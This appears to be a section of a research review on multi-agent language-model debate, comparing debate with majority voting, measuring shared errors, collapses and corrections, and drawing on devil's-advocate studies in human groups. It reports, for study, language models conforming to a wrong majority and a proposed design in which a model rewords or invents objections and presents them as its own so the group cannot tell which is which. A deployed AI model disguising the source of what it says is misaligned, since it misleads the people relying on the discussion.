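*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which agents only keep counts of answers and have no concepts or arguments. Each agent has a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. To reply, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1) based on its counts, then draws an answer using those probabilities. On average, its chance of giving an answer equals its belief in that answer. After each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it has seen, including its own.

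Take three identical agents, each with a count of 1 for the truth and 3 for an error. Each one's belief in the truth is 1/4, or 0.25, so on average 0.75 of the three answers will be right. Once an agent has added the three answers to its counts, its expected belief is

(1 + 0.75) / (4 + 3) = 1.75 / 7 = 0.25

which is where it started. The same thing happens with any other numbers. If an agent has belief p and a total count of S, and sees N answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is (pS + pN) / (S + N), which is p again. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. Choi and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The urn's mix drifts in any one run, but on average it stays the same.

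Individual debates do change beliefs. For the three agents in the example, the possibilities after one round are:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.57 |

Debate moves some groups towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects cancel out. So debate tends to preserve a shared error in the sense that it has no built-in tendency to remove it. This doesn't mean that debate makes the error worse on average.

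Unlike debate, majority voting magnifies whichever answer is already ahead. If each agent's belief in the truth starts at 0.25, a vote before any debate is right 15.6% of the time with three agents and 1.7% of the time with fifteen. If that belief starts at 0.75, a vote among three agents is right 84.4% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that with enough agents the vote is almost certain to be right, but they assume that the truth starts with more belief than any other answer. If an error starts with the most belief, the same proof implies that with enough agents the vote is almost certain to be wrong.

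A vote taken after debate falls between these cases. In the same model, one round of debate raises the accuracy of a three-agent vote from 15.6% to 17.2% when each agent's belief in the truth starts at 0.25, and lowers it from 84.4% to 82.8% when that belief starts at 0.75. Agents that have seen the same answers are more likely to be right or wrong together, so voting magnifies their initial tendency less, whether they lean toward the truth or the error.

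### How well does the counting model fit?

The martingale result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, as do agents that work alone. The condition can fail when each agent reads answers from only some of the others, and Choi and colleagues give counterexamples with agents arranged in a line and in a ring.

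Even when agents start with different beliefs, their average belief is still a martingale if they all read one another and have equal total counts, so a round of debate doesn't change the average in expectation. Suppose that one sceptic gives the truth a belief of 0.75 and four other agents give it 0.05, each with a total count of 4. After one round, the others' expected belief rises to 0.13 and the sceptic's falls to 0.44, which leaves the expected average at 0.19.

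In this highly simplified model, agents count answers and ignore reasons, although Batra and colleagues found that peers influenced agents mostly through their reasoning. The model also weights every answer equally, whereas Batra and colleagues' agents gave extra weight to text labelled as their own. To represent a false premise, the model must include "the question is mistaken" among the possible answers. An answer with a count of zero can never appear, just as a colour missing from Pólya's urn can never be drawn.

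The average accuracy of individual agents nevertheless stayed fairly flat in Choi and colleagues' debates. Between the first and fifth rounds, Qwen2.5-7B went from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions and from 79.0% to 78.7% on a sentence-completion test. But it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% after one exchange. The martingale is therefore a useful approximation, but debate sometimes raises or lowers accuracy.

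Across seven tests, a simple vote among five copies of Qwen was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. For Llama, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%. Choi and colleagues also found that the software used to extract answers can reverse such comparisons. On school word problems, an extraction method from earlier work gave debate 75.3% and voting 67.0%, but a more reliable one gave debate 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the gains from debate in older studies may therefore come from answers that were easier to extract.

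### What would tip the balance towards the truth?

The martingale depends on right and wrong answers influencing agents equally. Choi and colleagues removed this symmetry by preventing agents from changing a correct answer. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires already knowing the answers, so they also tried having agents keep or copy the majority's answer. That improved average accuracy, but it strengthens the error when the majority is wrong.

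Weighting answers by confidence is a more practical way to give right answers more influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. They prove that expected belief in the truth rises if more confident answers are more often right and agents weight answers by confidence. In the three-agent example, one round would raise expected belief from 0.25 to 0.31 if right answers counted double, but lower it to 0.20 if wrong answers did.

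Zhu and colleagues had to train their models to state confidence accurately and to use other models' confidence. After training, debate with Qwen2.5-7B beat a simple vote on all eight tests, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. This gain may not carry over to false premises, since *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that signs of a model's confidence barely distinguished questions with false presuppositions from sound ones.

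They also tried to start debates from more varied answers, by generating ten and choosing the set of five with the most distinct answers. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But this doesn't change how agents update, and it doesn't help if all ten answers contain the same mistake. Answers from copies of the same model don't vary much. Without this selection, five Qwen answers included only 1.45 distinct answers on average.

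Criticism can also tip the balance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a step in which each agent examines the discussion for itself and adds extra counts for the answers it finds convincing. They define the *critique advantage* δ as

δ = E[extra count for the truth] − m · p

where m is the total extra count and p is the agent's current belief in the truth. With N answers in view and each peer answer worth one count, the expected new belief is

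p + δ / (S + m + N)

If δ is positive, belief in the truth tends to rise. If δ is zero, belief is again a martingale, and if it is negative, criticism makes the agent less likely to be right. Even with a constant advantage, the gains shrink each round as the counts grow. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful.

Liu and colleagues trained models to judge between conflicting solutions to maths problems. Before the training, one round of debate lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 0.6 points compared with a vote, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.9 points. But they trained only on problems that the model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, which left out the problems that every attempt got wrong.

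### Can debate beat a vote?

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can be right more often than a vote, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) set out the proof's assumptions in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Like Estornell and Liu, Hu and colleagues treat messages as evidence about a latent concept. They also assume a "correct seed", meaning that at least one agent's initial response fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept.

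When at least one agent starts with the right answer (a seed), expected accuracy in the next round is higher than when none does. Under some further conditions, the debate is also right more often than a vote on the opening answers. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations, and the three-agent example supports this view. At least one of the three agents gives the right answer 57.8% of the time, and in those cases expected belief in the truth rises to 0.33. In the other 42.2% of cases it falls to 0.14, so the overall average stays at 0.25.

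A seed may be too weak to change an agent's mind. In the lemon example, four explanations of the cure raise the odds in its favour from 3:2 to 24:1. An objection that is ten times as likely under the true concept lowers them to 2.4:1, so the agent still favours the cure. An objection that is fifty times as likely lowers them to about 1:2, and the agent changes its mind.

When all agents in a group share a false premise, no opening message contains the correction, so the group starts without a seed. Hu and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply unless one appears later. Yoa and colleagues' system is unlikely to produce one, because it consults other agents only when the leading agent's answer looks uncertain, and an agent can be confidently wrong.

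### Does a dissent instruction meet any of these conditions?

A dissent instruction adds criticism, but whether it favours the truth depends on what the agent attacks. Suppose the instruction leads each of the three agents to add two extra counts. If one count supports the truth and the other supports the error, expected belief in the truth rises from 0.25 to 0.31. If both counts support the error, expected belief in the truth falls to 0.19.

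The second case resembles premise-preserving disagreement because all the criticism still supports the error. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the critique advantage is negative even though the discussion has become more varied.

Requiring an agent to attack the premise itself would help a group when the premise is false but harm it when the premise is true. In *PremiseSQL*, models that were told a question was flawed rejected most of the sound questions too. Instructing an agent to dissent also does not make its confidence a better guide to the truth.

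The most promising possibility is that an instruction to dissent leads an agent to correct the shared error. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* found that models can often identify flaws that they don't report unless asked. Such a correction could start the process Hu and colleagues describe. The agent would have to state it openly, because an agent that keeps its objection private and repeats the majority's answer reinforces the error.

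Giving agents different roles doesn't by itself guarantee any of this. Choi and colleagues gave five copies of Qwen different professions, such as mathematician and lawyer. On school maths, two rounds of debate scored 80.3% and a vote scored 93.7%, while on medical questions debate scored slightly higher, 84.2% to 82.4%. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.5, as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert who judged whether a claim followed from a fixed set of evidence. Debate helped in some cases but not all, and according to the paper it "cannot reveal a source that no agent received".

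### How often do different models make the same mistake?

These theories would matter less if groups could avoid shared errors by combining different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on about 14,000 questions from the Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models on about 12,000 questions from Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

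When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture, but more accurate models also agreed more often even when they had neither in common. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

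Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting options by using other models' wrong answers as their baseline. They then examined which kinds of difference among 38 models are associated with fewer shared mistakes.

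One study estimated how much structure two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts had in common by measuring how well the responses compressed together, after adjusting for length and which characters appeared. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of tests, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). After controlling for shared structure, differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. Five-model groups chosen for structural difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote. These were differences between models, but the result is another reason not to assume that more varied messages mean more independent errors.

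Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a case closer to a shared premise: two models that both accept the same false claim. They call this *false agreement*. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces the 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

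Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models, using detectors trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Mixing model families may still be worthwhile, but in these tests it did little to stop two models from accepting the same falsehood.

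### The ceiling on choosing among existing answers

Shared errors also limit what a group can gain by choosing among its members' answers. According to Gorbett and colleagues' summary, Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that how often all the models fail at once limits the gain from voting or routing (sending each question to one chosen model). If all the models get the same 8% of questions wrong, even a perfect method of choosing can score at most 92%, because there is no right answer to choose for those questions.

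Voting can fall well short of that ceiling. If one model has the right answer but most of the others make the same mistake, the right answer loses the vote. Extra voters add little when their errors overlap. Kohli (2026) found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

The ceiling doesn't limit debate in the same way, because agents in a debate can write new answers. Du and colleagues' arithmetic examples include groups whose agents all began with wrong answers and finished with the right one. In the counting model, when three agents have all just answered wrongly, each still has a 1 in 7 chance of being right in the next round. Hao and colleagues measured less than half that rate for agents with no correct peer.

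When all agents start from the same false premise, a vote on their opening messages cannot correct it. The chance that debate corrects it is the chance that an agent later raises the objection. If the model cannot produce that objection, the correction has to come from outside the exchange, for example from a document or a record of earlier corrections.

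## How often does ordinary debate repair a wrong group answer?

Debate without any special rule for dissent sometimes turns a wrong group answer into a right one, and sometimes does the reverse. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each happens. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction*, Li and colleagues therefore sort debates by whether the majority answer was right before and after the discussion. They call a change from wrong to right a *correction* and the opposite change a *collapse*.

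In one test, three copies of GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The copies then debated each question for three rounds.

| | Right majority after debate | Wrong majority after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority before debate | 146 (preserved) | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| Wrong majority before debate | 5 (corrections) | 43 (unrepaired) | 48 |
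| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, a net loss of one question, but the majority switched between right and wrong on eleven questions. Debate repaired 10.4% of the wrong majorities and overturned 3.9% of the right ones. The losses outnumbered the repairs because the group started with about three times as many right majorities as wrong ones.

How often agents change their answers is not very informative, since they can switch to a wrong answer as well as a right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate during debate, but the Llama groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and the Sonnet groups lost 2.2%.

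### Would it be better to stop the debate?

Li and colleagues' main data set contains 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of the same model. It includes 253 collapses, of which 149 began in the first round of discussion. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had one collapse each in 200 debates. The other 251 came from four small open-weight models.

| Model | Debates | Collapses (share of right majorities) | Corrections (share of wrong majorities) |
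|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 (8.5%) | 98 (9.9%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 (10.2%) | 174 (16.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 (5.1%) | 461 (39.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 (5.4%) | 71 (49.3%) |
| All four | 6,525 | 251 (8.0%) | 804 (23.8%) |

Corrections outnumbered collapses for every model, but the margin varied widely. Qwen3-4B produced more than half of all corrections, while Llama had nearly as many collapses as corrections.

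Some debates do harm, so Li and colleagues test rules for stopping them early, using *signed replay*. Wherever a rule would have stopped a saved debate, they replace the final majority answer with the initial one. The rule gains a point for each collapse it prevents and loses a point for each correction it discards. Stopping all 6,525 debates would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This would be worthwhile only to someone who considers a collapse at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

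Stopping only the risky debates was also difficult. Li and colleagues challenged each model with counterarguments of four strengths, with and without a note that others agreed, and counted how often it switched. Model families that switched more also tended to collapse more in debate, though a model's initial accuracy predicted this almost as well. They then used these switching rates in a rule for deciding which debates to stop, tuning it on three models and testing it on the fourth. The tuned rule never stopped a debate, because every version that did had prevented more corrections than collapses on the models used for tuning.

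A simpler rule stops a debate if the majority changes in the first round, but an early change can lead to either a collapse or a correction. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, the rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, which initially made it look better. However, all the collapses in that set came from four Qwen models whose responses were mostly cut off by a length limit before they stated a final answer. When Li and colleagues reran those models with thinking mode off, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

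Unreadable answers can also distort the count of corrections. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared to correct 47 of 87 wrong majorities and lost 10 of 111 right ones. However, 40 of its 198 debates had no readable initial majority, and Li and colleagues counted these as wrong. In some of the apparent corrections, the software may simply have been unable to read the answer until after the debate. Mistral Small 4, which had few unreadable majorities, corrected 21 wrong majorities and lost 20 right ones on the same test.

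### When the agents start out divided

These correction rates combine groups in quite different situations. With three agents, a "wrong majority" can mean that all three gave the same wrong answer, or that two did and the third was right. It can also mean that all three gave different answers, because Li and colleagues break ties alphabetically in the main data set. Ties accounted for about 10% of the majorities in their publicly released records.

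Their follow-up on reasoning models treats ties as undecided, so it shows what happens to groups with no majority. It covers eleven combinations of model, mode and test, using open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark called MATH. Added together, the results are as follows. (The number of undecided groups that ended right follows from the reported accuracies.)

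| Before debate | Debates | Right majority after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right majority | 10,918 | 10,596 (97.1%) |
| No majority | 887 | 325 (36.6%) |
| Wrong majority | 2,491 | 281 (11.3%) |

Debate lost 322 right majorities and repaired only 281 wrong ones, so the whole net gain came from groups that had started without a majority. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the clearest example. On MMLU-Pro it lost 87 right majorities and repaired 42 wrong ones, but its accuracy was 47.2% both before and after debate, because 45 undecided groups settled on the right answer. (A few groups were undecided because answers were missing, and a collapse here includes a right majority that ends in a tie.)

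All eleven combinations had both collapses and corrections, so reasoning eliminated neither. The share of wrong majorities that debate repaired ranged from 3.3% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro to 32.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics problems. Longer reasoning reduced both collapses and corrections. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to medium effort on MMLU-Pro, its initial accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.6%, collapses fell from 43 to 33, and corrections fell from 78 to 49. The share of wrong majorities that debate repaired also fell, from 16.0% to 12.2%. Perhaps the errors that remain after longer reasoning are also the hardest for peers to correct.

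Models that disagree at first can also end up agreeing on the wrong answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate MMLU-Pro questions from eight subjects. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. After three exchanges, all three agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9%. They had already reached a wrong consensus on 278 of the 469 after one exchange. The share of initial disagreements that ended in wrong consensus was highest in law, at 34.8%, and lowest in mathematics, at 12.1%.

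In some of the 469 cases, two of the three models may have been wrong from the start and the third joined them later, so debate did not necessarily make the answer worse. Majority-vote accuracy also rose during the debates in every subject, from 60.8% to 66.7% in law and from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering. The published totals imply that at least 69% of the disputed questions ended in unanimous agreement on the right answer. A group that starts divided therefore usually benefits from debate, but its final agreement is weak evidence that it is right. Across all the questions, about one in seven unanimous final answers was wrong.

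Wang and colleagues tried to catch cases where models agree on a wrong answer by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers. The method averages the probabilities that the models give each option and keeps every option above a threshold set using questions with known answers. If more than one option remains, a person decides. This flagged 81.9% of the wrong consensuses, along with 31.9% of the right ones. Flagging any answer with an average probability below 95% did about as well, catching 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and 26.8% of the right ones. Models that all choose the same answer can thus still give some probability to other options. In mathematics they gave very little, and the conformal method caught only 11.4% of the wrong consensuses.

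### When a right minority faces a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, looked more closely at agents outvoted by a majority. They used logic puzzles in which agents must work out each player's role from what the players say. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and a spy may do either. A team, usually of three models, first proposes a role for every player. It then discusses the players one at a time, and each agent may revise its view of a player after the discussion.

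Before each discussion, Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent was in the majority and whether it was right. Agents in a right majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority ended up right 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% with GPT-5-mini, but only 3.6% in one team of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates are for one agent's view of one player, so whole groups could have recovered more or less often.

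Such reversals were relatively rare, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they had the strongest positive association with the group's final accuracy. The association was stronger in puzzles with more players. A positive association makes sense because an agent that leaves a wrong majority may change the result of the vote, while staying in a correct majority doesn't. But the association doesn't show what caused the agents to switch.

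Overall, debate improved results on these puzzles far more than on exam questions. Teams completely solved 69.3% of four-player puzzles after debate, up from 17.3%, and 36.0% of eight-player puzzles, up from 3.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from extra computation, because Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents reconsidered each player on their own, without debate. Using stronger models helped more than changing the procedure. Accuracy showed no statistically clear change when agents went through the players a second time, took them in a different order or saw one another's confidence scores.

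### When every agent starts with the same wrong answer

A unanimous error is the closest of these starting points to a shared false premise, and the one with the least evidence. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues separate unanimous errors from other wrong majorities. In Wang and colleagues' debates, 117 of the 586 wrong consensuses came from groups that had agreed unanimously at the start. But they don't report how many groups were unanimously wrong at the start, so we can't calculate how many of those recovered.

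Indirect evidence suggests that groups rarely recover from a wrong answer. In Hao and colleagues' artificial discussions, an agent with no correct peer ended up right only 5.6% of the time. Li and colleagues found that among groups with a right majority, initial disagreement predicted collapse well, scoring 0.878, where 0.5 is chance. Groups that agree from the start seem much more stable, and if this is also true when they are wrong, debate will seldom change their answer.

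In a small test closer to the false-premise case, Li and colleagues had copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite debate 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for popular falsehoods. On 42 questions, the majority was right before the debate and stayed right. The other eight started without a right majority, and debate corrected none of them. Eight cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and some of those groups may have been divided rather than mostly wrong.

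Shared mistakes are also common among debates that fail. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several debate methods on 13 tests and classified 100 failed debates by hand. It attributed 65% of the failures to "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, the right answer came up during the debate, but the final step for choosing the group's answer didn't select it. These percentages don't show how often debates fail. The "collective delusion" category also doesn't distinguish mistakes that every agent made independently from those that spread from a single agent. Only the first kind counts as a shared error here.

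More discussion may not help much either. In *M3MAD-Bench*, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as the number of rounds increased, and on one set of mathematics problems it declined slightly after the early rounds. Adding agents helped somewhat more, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to include one with the right answer.

### How exam questions differ from false premises

A correction is easier to find on a multiple-choice exam because the right answer is among the options, even if none of the agents chose it. If an agent abandons a wrong answer to a ten-option question and picks another at random, it has a one-in-nine chance of being right. With the lemon cure, an agent that abandons the alkalinity explanation can turn to any number of other wrong explanations, and it has no list of options that includes rejecting the cure altogether.

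The scoring may miss an agent's rejection of the question. Li and colleagues' prompt requires every response to end with the letter of an option. If an agent wrote that the question was mistaken, their software would either find no letter and leave the agent out of the vote, or pick up a letter from the text and count that as the agent's answer.

The agents can also work many exam answers out again from the question. In the logic puzzles, they can test a proposed set of roles against what every player said. Debate seems to help more on such tasks than on tests of knowledge. In *M3MAD-Bench*, debate among copies of Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.2% on mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for a single direct answer, but on a test of general knowledge it scored only 77.4% against 76.4%. (A simple vote among five answers already reached 82.8% on the mathematics problems.)

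Wynn and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they tested ten groups of three agents, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in various combinations. Compared with a vote on the initial answers, debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. On grade-school mathematics, it raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. The models are old, and many of the differences are within the margin of error, but common-sense accuracy fell in every group. One common-sense question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". Agents can't calculate the answer, so they have to rely on associations they learned in training, much as they would to reject the lemon cure from memory.

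Exam questions may be harder than false premises in another respect. A model often gets a difficult exam question wrong because it lacks the necessary knowledge, which its copies lack too. With a false premise, the model may well be able to spot the error but not report it unless asked, as often happened in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. Correction rates from ordinary debate could therefore understate how often a group would correct a false premise if something prompted its members to question it.

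## What does a devil's advocate change in human groups and among language models?

When every member of a group agrees, nobody has a reason to reopen the question. Human institutions have long dealt with this by appointing someone to disagree. The title "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where an official argued against canonizing each proposed saint.

The psychologist Irving Janis brought the idea into research on decision-making with *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He examined American foreign-policy failures, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and argued that close-knit advisers had put agreement ahead of realistically weighing the alternatives. He recommended, among other remedies, that at least one member play devil's advocate at each meeting. He also warned that the role can become a token one, in which the group hears the usual objections, feels it has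 considered them and carries on. Janis relied on case studies of decisions whose outcomes he already knew, so he proposed a cause but didn't test it.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three procedures in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, using 120 MBA students who worked on a business case in small groups. In devil's advocacy, half of the group made a recommendation and the other half criticised it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the second half instead built a rival recommendation from opposite assumptions. In the consensus procedure, members talked until they agreed. Both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus, though members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and its decision.

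Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, which is the result most relevant to false premises. In dialectical inquiry, someone has to write down the group's assumptions and then argue from the opposite ones, whereas a devil's advocate can criticise the recommendation without mentioning the assumptions behind it.

In a meta-analysis of the period's experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an "expert" procedure, in which decision-makers receive a single recommendation that nobody opposes. This suggests that an assigned critic is better than none, but not that one is as good as a member who really disagrees.

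### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a dissenter who really held the minority view with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The authentic dissenter led other people to produce more and better solutions than any of the assigned advocates did. In a related experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that an assigned advocate could lead people to think of further support for the view they already held, which resembles premise-preserving disagreement. Both experiments measured the ideas people came up with, so neither shows that groups with an authentic dissenter make better decisions.

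In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to study how groups search for information. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one member favoured a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. This result, too, concerns what groups chose to read, not how well they decided.

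People may discount an advocate because they know that the advocate is playing a part. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, list perceived inauthenticity among the drawbacks of the role, along with the risk to the advocate's standing in the group. They propose a chat system in which members privately send their objections to a language model, which rewords them and presents them to the group as its own. If nobody has sent an objection, the model makes one up. The group can't tell which kind it is reading, although only the first kind shows that a member has doubts. (They describe a design and report no test of it.)

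An agent reading a transcript is in a similar position, because an instructed objection and a spontaneous one can look identical. Language-model agents have no careers to protect, so part of the explanation for humans doesn't apply to them. But assigned dissent is still weaker evidence, because an agent told to object would have objected to a true claim too.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

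*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports the human result closest to the problem of a shared false premise. In a *hidden profile*, the evidence for the best option is split among the group's members, so nobody can identify that option alone. In the study, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. When all the members first preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even if no member preferred the right candidate, and better still if one did.

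In human groups, breaking unanimity can improve a decision even when the dissenter is also wrong. But the members of these groups already had all the evidence they needed between them, and disagreement gave them a reason to share it. Copies of one model have no private evidence to share, so disagreement can at most bring out something the model learned in training but hasn't yet written down.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave a similar task to 138 groups of three people who chatted online. Each member saw six ratings for each of three candidates, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else saw. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each message, it scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, to prompt a quiet member or to argue for an alternative as devil's advocate. If the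 highest score was above 70, it sent the corresponding message. The devil's advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without objections, so this is a form of conditional dissent. The model wasn't given the ratings or told which candidate was best.

Fifteen of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate without the model, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with the model (95% interval 1.15 to 6.28). Groups also revealed more private facts about the best candidate when the model addressed everyone, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

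A process can therefore help people find the right answer without using any information about what it is. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the devil's advocate, though, because the three kinds of message were tested together. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the model made unanimous votes of any kind much more likely. Some of the gain may come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favour of the right candidate. The members also did not share an error at the start, since each one's information pointed to a different candidate.

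### Disagreement that lasts for a while

Even if disagreement helps a group to search, more of it may not be better. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) explains why, using a mathematical model of a scientific community. Each scientist must choose between two methods without knowing which succeeds more often. In each round, the scientists use whichever method they currently think is better, observe the results, share them with the colleagues they are connected to and update their beliefs.

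When all the researchers in a community see each other's results, a few unlucky early trials can convince them all that the better method is worse. They then stop using it, so they don't collect the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers largely dropped after a discouraging study in 1954 and took up again in the 1980s.

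Two changes can prevent this. The scientists can have fewer connections, so that unlucky results spread slowly, or they can start with stronger opinions, so that a few results don't change their minds. Either change keeps both methods in use until the evidence is good enough to show which is better. But with both changes together, the scientists disagree for so long that many are still using the worse method at the end. The useful diversity is therefore *transient*, which means it lasts long enough for evidence to accumulate and then ends.

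*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reviews models of collective problem-solving and finds that many different ways of improving a group's results work by delaying its convergence. The size of the benefit is less certain. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran a model like Zollman's with other settings and found that sparse connections helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two methods were almost equally good.

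This is the best theoretical case for making a dissent instruction temporary, since a devil's advocate who never stops can keep a group from settling on a true answer. But the benefit in Zollman's model comes from the new data that scientists collect while they disagree, and an ordinary debate among language models produces no new data. The benefit also depends on at least one scientist still using the better method when the disagreement begins. If every scientist starts out sure that the worse method is better, they all use it and have no disagreement to prolong.

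### One dissenter against a majority of models

Experiments on single dissenters among language models copy a classic design from psychology. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer, and many people repeated it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, replaced the lines with quiz questions and the assistants with scripted participants in a chat. They kept only factual questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, and had it answer last, after up to nine participants had chosen the same wrong option.

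All the models conformed to some extent, and more so when they had been less confident in their original answer. Conformity depended on the participants agreeing with each other. When the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B hardly fell as their number grew.

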